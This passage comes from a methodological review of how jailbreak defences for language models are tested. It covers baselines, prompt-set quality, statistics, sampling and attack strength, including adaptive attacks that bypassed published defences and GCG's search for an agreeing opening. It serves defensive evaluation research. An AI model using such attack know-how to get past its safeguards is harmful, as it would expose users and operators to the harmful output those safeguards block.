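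Two models are too few to settle this, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B differ in training data and chat format, among other things. A better test would take one base model and save copies at several stages of safety training. It would run the same attack prompts on each copy with no defence, with Self-Reminder, and with an equally long reminder about something irrelevant, such as spelling. If Xu and colleagues are right, the relative reduction from Self-Reminder should grow with each stage, while the irrelevant reminder should have little effect at any stage. Adding copies trained only to follow instructions would show how much of the effect comes from obeying the operator.

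### Refusal and incapacity

A model's undefended ASR can be low because the model is safe or because it can't interpret the attack. Many jailbreaks disguise a request as code, reversed text or a puzzle, which the model has to decode before it can answer. A small model may fail to do this.

Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of their requests when they asked directly, a rate they call the clean ASR. Rewriting the same requests with the 16 attacks lowered the rate to 24.8% on average.

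To see what happened, they matched the outputs prompt by prompt and counted two kinds of change. Induced harmfulness is the share of prompts where the direct request got a safe answer and the attack got a harmful one. Attack suppression is the reverse, the share where the direct request got a harmful answer and the attack got a safe one. The quantities fit together as follows:

ASR under attack = clean ASR + induced harmfulness − attack suppression

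For Ministral-8B, the attacks overcame a refusal in about 9% of cases and spoiled a harmful answer in about 39%. The calculation is 55.2 + 8.7 − 38.9 = 25.0, slightly above the printed 24.8 because some outputs lack a verdict.

The same sum changes the comparison between the hosted and open models:

| Models, under the same 16 attacks | Clean ASR | Induced harmfulness | Attack suppression | ASR under attack |
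|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosted | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |
| Five open | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |

By the last column, the open models are about ten points more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but the attacks induced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups. The difference of 0.8 points has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 1.3, so it could easily be zero. The groups differ in how often they answered harmful requests without any attack, and in how often an attack stopped them from giving such an answer.

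Suppression does not prove that the model was unable to understand the disguised request. An odd disguise might alert a model that would have answered the plain request, leading it to genuinely refuse. But Hong and colleagues compared matched outputs and found cases where the model answered the direct request and could not parse the transformed one. A tester could check for this more systematically by disguising harmless requests in the same way. If the model cannot answer those either, its failure to answer the harmful ones is little evidence of safety.

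When a model can't decode an attack, a defence has less room to show a gain. On Ministral-8B, a defence tested only under those attacks can gain at most 24.8 points, even though the model complies with more than half of the direct requests. A more capable successor with identical safety training might decode more of the attacks, and the same defence would then show a larger gain. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording three outputs for each prompt: the response to the direct request, to the attack, and to the attack with the defence in place.

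In the extreme case, a model can be counted as safe because it returns no text. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* reports that Phi-3 and Mistral-7B fell for none of 94 prompt injections, but both frequently returned empty responses, which the study counts as "non-vulnerable". The study suggests that an internal safety mechanism may have blocked the output, but a software fault or an unsuitable prompt format would also produce empty responses. In the study's separate jailbreak test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 completed none of its 73 runs but is listed with zero vulnerable responses.

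With a protective system prompt, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model in that study had an ASR near zero, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had one of about 39%. But only one jailbreak in 73 had succeeded on that DeepSeek model without any defence, and 18 of its other runs had timed out. The study also used a different, more advanced set of prompts for the defended models, so subtracting the defended rate from the undefended one would not give the gain from the defence.

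### Steering settings that do not transfer

Internal defences also depend on the model because they require choosing which layers to change and by how much. Models differ in their number of layers and the size of their activations, so a change that is small for one model may be too large for another.

Si and colleagues tested this with spectral editing of activations (SEA). The method collects activations from positive and negative examples and finds the directions that vary most closely with each. It then projects the model's activations to keep the positive directions and remove the negative ones. One version targets truthfulness and the other targets social bias, so any effect on safety is a side effect. For the bias version, Si and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of examples and edited the top two layers of the three smaller models. They used the same settings for those three models and slightly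 different ones for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The table gives the share of direct HarmBench requests that each model refused. The last column is for contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering method described by Panickssery and colleagues, using a vector meant to increase refusal.

| Model | No defence | SEA, truthfulness | SEA, bias | CAA, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | 67.0% | 51.0% | 75.0% |
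| Llama-2-7B | 98.5% | 98.5% | 84.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 90.5% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 84.0% |

The bias version lowered refusals by 14.5 points on Llama 2 and by 83.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. The truthfulness version made almost no difference to the three small models but eliminated refusals on the largest.

The edited models probably did not start giving dangerous advice when they collapsed. Their open-ended answers scored at or near the bottom of the scale, so much of the text must have been useless. Si and colleagues' phrase search counts a broken model as complying if it never produces "I cannot". The 99% ASR that they report for Llama-3.1-8B with the bias version, under both GCG and AutoDAN, has the same weakness. Incapacity makes a model look dangerous here, which is the opposite of its effect in Ministral's case.

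CAA failed less severely. Si and colleagues steered all the small models at layer 13 with a strength of 2. Under AutoDAN, the refusal vector lowered the ASR from 76% to 10.5% on Mistral but raised it from 71% to 77% on Llama-3.1-8B. Under GCG, it lowered the ASR by 39 points on Mistral and 8.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 6 on Llama-2-7B, which belongs to the family on which Panickssery and colleagues developed the method. A vector built for sycophancy lowered the ASR under both attacks on Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B, but made ordinary answers much worse.

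A bad result with fixed settings is fair evidence of what someone would get by copying a published configuration onto a new model, but much weaker evidence about the method itself, which might work well at another layer or strength. If researchers instead tune their own method for each model and run its rivals with default settings, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Si and colleagues suggest searching for settings automatically within a fixed budget, which would at least give every method the same chance.

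Prompt-based defences don't require a choice of layers, but they can still reduce an attack's success on one model and increase it on another. SAGE, which prompts the model to judge a request's safety before answering it, reduced AutoDAN's success from 71% to 1% on Llama-3.1-8B but increased it from 76% to 100% on Mistral.

### The system prompt as part of the baseline

The "undefended" model in a test may already have some protection. If its system prompt contains safety instructions, they already stop some attacks that would otherwise count towards the defence's gain.

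Si and colleagues tested the default Llama 2 system prompt as a separate method, and their results show how large this part can be. On Mistral-7B, the prompt alone cut the ASR under GCG from 78% to 10%. The next table uses their figures to calculate the gain from goal prioritization twice, first relative to the model without a system prompt and then relative to the model with the Llama 2 prompt.

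| Model and attack | ASR, no system prompt | ASR, Llama 2 prompt | ASR, goal prioritization | Gain from first baseline | Gain from second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 78.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 77.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 76.0% | 61.0% | 0.5% | 75.5 points | 60.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 58.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 52.5 points | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 71.0% | 52.5% | 3.0% | 68.0 points | 49.5 points |

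A gain of 52.5 points against GCG on Llama-3.1-8B disappears when the baseline model has an ordinary safety prompt. Most of the gain against AutoDAN remains, so the choice of baseline can also change which attack a defence seems to handle best.

Both baselines are useful. A researcher who wants to know what the defence does by itself needs the bare model. An operator who already has a system prompt wants to know what the defence would add to it. Even the last column is only a rough guide to that, because it compares goal prioritization as a replacement for the prompt, not an addition to it. The two together might do better than either alone, or their instructions might interfere with each other.

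The baseline also includes any system prompt the model already has, even one unrelated to the defence. Nakao and Takemoto's robot controller ran with a long system prompt describing its role, its 11 skills and the layout of the patient's room. A reminder added to that prompt competes with many more instructions than one added to an empty chat. Testers may not know everything the baseline contains when the model is hosted, because any checks the provider runs are active with and without the added defence. Hong and colleagues note that their hosted models differ from the open ones in serving policy as well as in size and safety training.

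### Which generations of model the tests cover

Most of the matched evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Si and colleagues' four models all date from those years, as do the two on which Xu and colleagues tested defences. Xu and colleagues also attacked newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, but without a defence. Even *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (September 2026) reports its Self-Reminder results on a 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, with an average attack success rate of 6.4% over nine attacks.

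Hong and colleagues tested newer hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nakao and Takemoto tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 without a defence, but applied Self-Reminder only to the least safe models. These studies therefore provide no matched results for the frontier models of late 2026.

Extrapolating to those models is risky because headroom and safety training may affect gains in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues found that attacks on undefended models succeeded on average 16.8% of the time on o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 61.9% on Mistral-7B, so gains in points would tend to be smaller on the first two. But relative reductions would tend to be larger if reminders do draw on existing safety training. Resistance also varies by attack. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReNeLLM still succeeded 79.5% of the time, while GPTFuzzer succeeded 1% of the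 time. Newer models aren't always more resistant either, since the same 13 attacks averaged 61.8% on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3, also from 2025, which is almost the same as on Mistral-7B.

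## Are the test prompts numerous and varied enough?

Even on a single model, a defence's gain depends on which harmful requests the tester sends. The number of requests also matters, because chance alone can move the attack success rate (ASR) by several points when the set is small.

### What the request sets contain

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety evaluations, lists 12 commonly used sets of harmful requests. Most contain between 100 and 500 requests, though the smallest has 40 and the largest 3,528. A large set isn't always varied. For example, one set of about 1,900 requests includes 20 that ask how to use cultural studies for a harmful purpose and differ only in that purpose.

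AdvBench has 520 requests, many of them nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of requests and counted a request as duplicated if it matched at least one other closely enough. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench was duplicated, and at 0.99, where the wording is almost the same, more than 11% was. There is no agreed threshold, so they compared AdvBench with an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of the GSM8K sample used for that comparison.

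Near-duplicate prompts make a test look more precise than it is. If the 520 requests came in pairs that always received the same verdict, they would provide only as much information as 260 requests, and the real margin of error would be about 40% wider than the usual formula gives.

Some AdvBench requests are also ones that a model arguably shouldn't refuse. Beyer and colleagues point to questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and not every developer would want its model to refuse these questions. If a model answers one as its developer intended, the test counts the answer as a successful attack, and a defence that blocks it receives credit for over-refusal.

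In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by starting from the usage policies of four AI companies. They wrote 510 requests in seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Two hundred are short, self-contained requests like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 come with an image. The remaining 100 come with a background passage, such as a profile of a voter to whom the model should write a misleading email. Answers that depend on such a passage are hard to find with a search engine, whereas many of the short requests ask for information that is already online.

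### How testers choose from them

Few papers use a whole set of test prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and report that papers often describe how they selected prompts poorly or not at all. Two tests "on HarmBench" can therefore use different requests. Si and colleagues used 200 of its requests. Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 in two experiments and all 300 text requests outside the copyright category in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, drew 100 at random from the 400 text requests, and explains that the smaller set left enough human labelling time to cover more attacks and models. Taking the first 100 is as good as a random draw only if the order of the file is unrelated to difficulty.

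Papers that combine several prompt sets also have to decide how much weight to give each one. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which introduces a steering defence, uses 625 random examples from the BeaverTails collection, all 520 AdvBench requests, and 100 each from MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. BeaverTails and AdvBench would together carry 85% of the weight in a pooled ASR, but half if the four sets' rates were averaged.

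Hong and colleagues chose their prompts by difficulty. They sampled 300 requests, 100 each from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. They sent these to 29 models without any attack or defence and scored the answers with seven judges. They kept the 50 requests that most often produced a harmful verdict (the easy half, averaging 89.3%) and the 50 that least often did (the hard half, averaging 46.4%).

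This choice strongly affects how large a gain can look. A defence that stopped half of the harmful answers in each group would gain about 45 points on the easy requests and 23 on the hard ones. The groups also differ in content, since 34 of the hard requests come from AIR-Bench but only two of the easy ones do. Hong and colleagues used no attack or defence results to select the requests, so the selection doesn't favour any particular method. But they left out the 200 requests of middling difficulty, so their averages come from a deliberately mixed set and not a typical sample of harmful requests.

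Whether a prompt counts as "easy" or "hard" depends on the models and judges used to sort the prompts. The average across both halves was about 68%, but in the main experiment, which used fewer models and a single judge, the clean ASR was only 10.3% on hosted models and 36.0% on open ones.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, balanced their set by subject instead, with 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all. They also screened the candidates by how several models responded, then had people check that each one could be turned into an attack. Equal numbers stop one hazard from dominating the average. But each prompt accounts for about four percentage points of its hazard's score, so a defence's apparent strength on privacy, for example, could depend on two or three requests.

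### How much of a difference could be chance?

Suppose the prompts are a random sample from a larger population of similar requests, and the true success rate in that population is p. The ASR on n prompts will then vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give an attack success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. In Beyer and colleagues' example, 75 of 150 attacks succeed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

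A defence gain is the difference between two such rates, so both contribute error. Say the ASR is 20% without a defence and 12% with it, and the tester measured each on a separate set of 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.052

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points. The gain is 8 points, give or take 10, so the defence may have done nothing. With 500 prompts in each set, the margin shrinks to 4.5 points, and the same gain is clearly above zero.

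Most testers send the same prompts with and without the defence, which allows a more sensitive test. Suppose that on one set of 100 prompts, 10 outputs changed from harmful to safe and 2 from safe to harmful. The rates are still 20% and 12%. If the defence had no real effect, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

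2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.04

This is an exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

Pairing, or testing the model on the same requests with and without the defence, largely cancels out differences in the requests' difficulty. Some requests get a harmful answer from almost any model and others from almost none. If the tester uses separate sets, one may happen to contain more easy requests, and the resulting difference can look like an effect of the defence.

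The advantage shrinks when a defence changes many outputs in both directions. If 14 outputs had become safe and 6 harmful, the gain would still be 8 points, but p would rise to 0.12. Backfire therefore reduces the gain and also weakens the evidence for it.

| Comparison of 20% with 12% | Gain | Approximate 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 100 prompts | 8 points | ± 10 points | 0.12 |
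| Separate sets of 500 prompts | 8 points | ± 4.5 points | 0.0006 |
| Same 100 prompts, 10 became safe and 2 harmful | 8 points | ± 6.6 points | 0.04 |
| Same 100 prompts, 14 became safe and 6 harmful | 8 points | ± 8.6 points | 0.12 |

The paired test needs the verdict on each prompt, so a reader can't run it from the two ASRs alone. The verdicts from the matched runs in *TERM* would make it possible. Few papers test for chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed three years of papers that measure ASR and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to examine how it varies.

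Papers that run significance tests don't always use the most suitable one. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models, with 250 results for each, using a test designed for separate samples. It finds significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models but doesn't correct for running 21 tests. If all seven models were equally vulnerable, about one pair would still appear significant by chance. Most of the 14 differences are therefore probably real, but any single result with a p-value just under 0.05 is doubtful.

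Rates near zero need a different formula. The simple margin of error for 0 successes in 200 is zero, which would mean the defence was certain to stop every future attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of input-level defences, therefore uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 1.9% for 0 in 200. That range is a better reading of the zero that Si and colleagues recorded for goal prioritization against GCG on Llama 2.

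### Resampling the prompts

Hong and colleagues average results over many models and attacks, all run on the same 100 prompts. A defence tested on five models against 20 attacks yields up to 10,000 pairs of outputs. These pairs are not independent observations, because if one model readily answers a request, the others often do too.

They use a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the prompts. The software picks 100 prompts at random from the original 100, putting each one back before picking the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It uses the same sample for every model, attack and defence, so that each defended output stays paired with its undefended counterpart. It then recalculates the average gain. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the gains form the confidence interval.

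GradSafe, which detects jailbreaks by their gradients, had a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.2. The interval excludes zero, so chance in sampling the prompts is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain is still tiny, at one fewer harmful output in about 77 attempts, or a relative reduction of about 3%. An operator deciding whether to install GradSafe would care much more about the size of the gain than about its statistical significance.

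The interval also covers only one source of uncertainty. Hong and colleagues kept the models, attacks and judge the same in every draw, so it doesn't show how GradSafe would do against 20 other attacks. RPO's gain changed sign when the judge changed, and neither judge's interval included zero. Under the main judge, RPO made matters worse, with a gain of −3.2 points and an interval from −4.3 to −2.1. With a search for refusal phrases as the judge, the gain on the same outputs was +2.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.5.

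### Prompts the defence has already met

Testing on more prompts doesn't help if the defence was tuned on those prompts or similar ones. Training-free defences can have this problem too, for instance if someone adjusts the strength of a steering vector until the ASR on the test prompts falls.

Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 requests for development and 410 for testing. Their rules forbid tuning an attack or defence on the test requests or on any with the same meaning. The second part matters because rewording a request does not make it new. Almost half of the requests in AdvBench have a near-copy, so a random split would put many requests in one set and their near-copies in the other. Moving to another benchmark may not solve this, since JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from AdvBench.

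The target model's safety training may also have included the test prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) searched safety training text for prompts from three test sets. It found only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, but 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 185 of them word for word. It then removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts from its results.

If test prompts leaked into the defence's development, only the defended ASR falls, which makes the gain look too large. If they leaked into the model's training data, the undefended ASR falls as well, so the defence has less room to lower it in percentage points.

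One remedy is to keep the test prompts secret. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official one. Beyer and colleagues propose that benchmarks release new prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Secret or changing prompts make it harder for outsiders to check a result, so organisers would have to keep old sets available for repeat runs.

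### One answer or many?

A test also samples the model's answers, usually once per prompt. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because testing then takes less computation. Hong and colleagues use it where they can. With greedy decoding, the same prompt normally gives the same answer, so repeating it would add no information.

Chat services usually pick tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly:

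probability(y) = exp(score(y)/T) / Σ exp(score(z)/T), summed over all tokens z

Suppose a model's first word can only be "Sorry", with a score of 4.5, or "Sure", with a score of 3. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry". At a temperature of 1, the model picks "Sure" and starts to comply 18% of the time, and at 0.8 it does so about 13% of the time. A test that used only greedy decoding would still record this model as safe.

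Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how many successes can be missed by collecting only one answer per request. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 AdvBench requests, from a subset without near-duplicates, in their original wording and at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. When they collected 100 answers per request, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and a stricter judge, a Qwen3 model that also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 50% of the requests as successes. The true figure may be lower, because some answers were incoherent or off topic and each extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

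If each answer has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The number of tries allowed per request can make the same defence look better or worse. If a defence cuts the chance that a single try succeeds from 1% to 0.1%, the gain on one try is only 0.9 points, but over 100 independent tries the success rate falls from 63% to 10%, a gain of 54 points. A defence that cuts the chance from 10% to 5% gains 5 points on one try but less than 1 point over 100, because almost every request then succeeds with or without the defence. The number of tries an attacker should get is part of the attack's budget.

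Repeated answers reduce the sampling noise in an estimate of p, but they can't replace a wider range of requests. Even a handful of identical answers is weak evidence. By the calculation in *Breaking the Assumptions*, it takes six refusals out of six to establish with 95% confidence that the model refuses more often than not, and five out of five is not enough.

### Other languages and longer conversations

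Most of the sets contain short English requests that the tester sends in a single message. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that safety training in one language does not fully carry over to others, and that models can become less robust over several turns. A defence may have the same weaknesses. Tests that use single English messages don't measure whether an English reminder works as well in front of a request in Zulu, or whether it still has any effect 20 messages into a conversation.

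Some attacks partly fill the language gap by translating the request. One of Hong and colleagues' 20 attacks does this, and it succeeded 9.0% of the time on undefended hosted models and 18.4% on open ones. Their platform has no multi-turn tests, and Maple and colleagues also test only single messages. More varied prompt sets are hard to build because their writers need to know the languages, most judge models have learned mainly from English, and in a conversation the tester's second message may depend on the model's first reply. Beyer and colleagues suggest collecting examples from records of real chats, which would at least show how people phrase harmful requests outside benchmarks.

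### When is a small set enough?

The main argument for small sets is that they need less compute. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for every prompt, so a fivefold increase in prompts can require more compute than a university group has. Beyer and colleagues, who want larger sets, concede that small ones let researchers try ideas quickly, and that 50 prompts were enough for one well-known study to show that attacks tailored to a model almost always succeed. They also cite work in which models' scores on 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted their scores on all of MMLU, which has more than 15,000. Choosing a small set this way may not work for testing defences, because a new defence can change which prompts are informative.

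The argument is sound when the effect is large. In Si and colleagues' test, goal prioritization cut AutoDAN's success on Mistral-7B from 76% to 0.5%. If 15 of 20 attacks had succeeded without the defence and none with it, the paired test would give a p-value below 0.0001. Small effects require more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in attack success from 20% to 12%, a tester needs about 330 prompts in each of two separate sets, or about 145 with pairing if the defence changes the outcome for 12% of prompts.

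*GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks, defends its choice of 200 prompts on similar grounds. Its 95% intervals for ASR average 6.2 points in width, while attacks usually differ by more than 10 points. But the width depends on the rate, and for yes-or-no verdicts with an ASR near 50%, the interval from 200 prompts is about 14 points wide. Rival defences may also differ by less than the attacks in that benchmark do.

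Beyer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every benchmark comes with a small, fixed development set as well as the full one. Researchers would use the small set to try out ideas and the full set for their main claims. Everyone would share the small set, so later teams would not have to rerun every rival method on a new selection of 50 prompts, as they do now when each paper saves effort by choosing its own. They acknowledge the risk that reviewers will come to accept results from the small set as sufficient, and that nobody will run the full one.

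## How strong was the attack used in the test?

A test result also depends on the attack that rewrites the harmful requests. If 2% of attempts succeed against a defended model, the defence may be strong, or the attack may be so weak that a more determined person could easily improve it.

### Replayed, standard and adaptive attacks

Testers use attacks in three main ways. A static test replays stored attack prompts, usually prepared without the defence in place. Researchers call these transferred attacks when the prompts come from a different model or setup. A standard attack test runs an existing program, such as GCG or PAIR, against the defended model, so the attack can adjust to what the model returns. In an adaptive test, the attacker also knows how the defence works and redesigns or tunes the attack to beat it.

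A low ASR supports a different claim in each type of test. In a static test, it shows that the defence stops prompts already in circulation, which is useful to an operator whose users copy jailbreaks from the web. In a standard attack test, it shows that the defence holds up against someone who runs a public attack tool on the system without tailoring it to the defence. Only an adaptive test gives much evidence about an attacker who knows of the defence, and then only for the attacks the tester tried.

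Static tests can exaggerate a gain because of how people choose the stored prompts. Suppose an attacker writes ten versions of each of 100 harmful requests, finds at least one version of every request that works on the undefended model, and stores it. The defence then lets any given version through 20% of the time, independently of the others. On the stored prompts, the ASR falls from 100% to about 20%, a gain of 80 points. But an attacker who can try all ten versions on the defended model succeeds on

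1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the requests, so the gain is only 11 points. The defence is equally good in both tests. The stored prompts do badly because the attacker picked them for a model that didn't have it.

Si and colleagues ran a transfer test, generating the GCG and AutoDAN prompts first and then measuring how well they worked on the tested models. The attacks therefore could not adapt to a defence, and the study's large gains for goal prioritization were measured against prompts that were not designed to get around it.

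Some of those gains may come from disrupting the attack rather than recognising harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary Llama 2 system prompt stopped most of the GCG prompts but far fewer of AutoDAN's. GCG's strings are brittle, as the SmoothLLM experiments showed, so almost any extra text might break some of them. Testing an irrelevant prompt of the same length, the control suggested earlier for Self-Reminder, would show how much of the drop in successful attacks comes from the prompt's safety instructions.

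Hong and colleagues ran each attack against the defended endpoint, meaning the model and its defence as a single system. PAIR and GPTFuzzer use the system's responses to choose what to try next, so they can get past a defence without any information about what it is. Other attacks in the study rewrite the request in a fixed way and don't use the reply, so running them against the endpoint is hardly different from replaying a stored prompt. Hong and colleagues chose general-purpose attacks and did not redesign them for particular defences, so their test was more informative than a static one but not fully adaptive.

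A standard attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with safety. Beyer and colleagues point out that most competitive attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a set phrase of agreement. A model that would normally use a different phrase to agree looks more robust than it is. Goal prioritization and SAGE both prompt the model to consider safety before it answers, which probably changes how its replies begin. A standard attack might therefore do badly against these defences even if the defended model were no harder to manipulate.

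One advantage of static tests is that the attack prompts are identical with and without the defence. If the attack searches again on the defended model, only the original harmful request is certain to be the same. When an output changes from safe to harmful, it may then look as if the defence backfired, even though the second search just found a better prompt. Running the attack twice on the undefended model and counting how many verdicts change would show roughly how often this happens.

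### What happened when attackers adapted

The argument for adaptive testing comes largely from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. Over the past decade, many teams published defences that did well in their own tests. Other researchers then broke these defences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Results became easier to compare once researchers agreed on limits, such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range, and set up public leaderboards. Even so, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of small pixel changes as largely unsolved.

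Rando and colleagues argue that language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Tests of image classifiers limit how much an attack can change the pixels, but there is no natural equivalent for language models, which should not produce harmful text whatever the input. An attack on an image classifier can also use a mathematical measure of the classifier's error as a guide, while no formula captures whether a paragraph is harmful. In work that Rando and colleagues cite, people with experience of jailbreaking still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Testers therefore can't treat the result of one standard automated attack as the worst case.

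Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, including fine-tuned models and trained detectors as well as prompt-based defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They warn that the success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

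Nasr and colleagues' result makes it hard to accept a near-zero ASR in a static test as evidence that a defence would stop a capable attacker. But they acknowledge that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks, and an operator who mostly sees copied jailbreaks might get much of the gain measured in a static test. That benefit may not last, because once someone posts a prompt that beats a popular defence, others can copy it.

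One successful adaptive attack refutes a claim that nobody can break a defence, but a failed one may only show that the tester lacked time or skill. A defence's designers may also not be keen to find an attack that breaks it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers still try to break their defence by hand, and that they release it in a form that outsiders can easily test.

### The same attack in different code

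Even with a standard attack, small software choices can change the baseline from which a tester calculates the gain. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with the first 100 HarmBench requests, changing one or two details at a time. They varied the chat template (the markers and fixed text that the software puts around each message), the number format (which sets how precisely the computer stores the model's weights), and the filter that removes attack strings a user couldn't type.

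| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| Looser filter, from widely used GCG software | 78% |
| Reference setup: Meta's template, strict filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all six as reasonable attempts that a researcher might make. With 100 requests, some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large for that. The drop is also surprising because Si and colleagues found that adding a system prompt made GCG much less successful on the same model. In Beyer and colleagues' test, the system message was already present when GCG searched for its string. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different system messages and counted successes differently, but it fits the idea that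 extra text can disrupt an attack prepared beforehand without doing much to stop one that searches with the text in place.

Some mistakes that weaken an attack are very hard to notice. Llama 2 begins each reply with a token for a blank space, which disappears when the software displays the text. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 91% when the code allowed for this token and 63% when it did not. If a defence's wrapper introduced this mistake into the defended run only, the tester would record a gain of 28 points even if the defence did nothing.

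The choice of helper model can matter as much. In ABJAttack, a second language model writes part of the attack prompt. Hong and colleagues changed only this helper, keeping the judge and the target, Qwen3-8B, fixed. The attack success rate was 61% with Vicuna-13B, 44% with GPT-4o-mini, 42% with GPT-5.2, and 27% when Qwen3-8B wrote its own attack. Vicuna-13B, the most effective helper, is an old model with little training in refusal. GPT-4o-mini refused 12 of the 100 requests and GPT-5.2 refused 14, and every refusal counted as a failed attack. A tester who switches to a newer, safer helper could therefore mistake a weaker attack for more robust targets.

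Errors in evaluation code can also invalidate a finding. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported that a steering defence stopped several types of attack but had a serious weakness against another. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

An attack's budget is the effort the tester allows it, measured in search steps, queries to the target, hours of computing or dollars. Attacks differ in which of these they use most. With its usual settings, PAIR uses up to 60 answers from the target and another 60 from its helper model. At 500 tokens per answer, Beyer and colleagues put this at 60,000 forward passes per request, less than a quarter of what GCG needs by default. But GCG searches on a copy of a model that the attacker controls, and may send the real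 target only one prompt.

Most papers report the ASR at one budget, usually the one that gives the highest rate with the resources available. The defence with the larger gain at a small budget may have the smaller gain at a large budget, as with repeated answers to the same prompt. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks, and the same rule works for defences.

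The unit used to measure the attack budget also matters, because a defence can change how much computing each query takes. SmoothLLM with ten copies makes the target model answer ten times for every prompt it receives. An attacker running everything on their own hardware for a fixed time would get roughly a tenth as many tries. If the limit were instead a fixed number of queries to a hosted service, the attacker would get as many tries as before, and the operator would do the extra computing.

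Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. That is a good way to test a claim that a defence is robust. It is less helpful for choosing between two defences that both eventually fail, because the number of attempts needed to break each one may be the only difference worth measuring.

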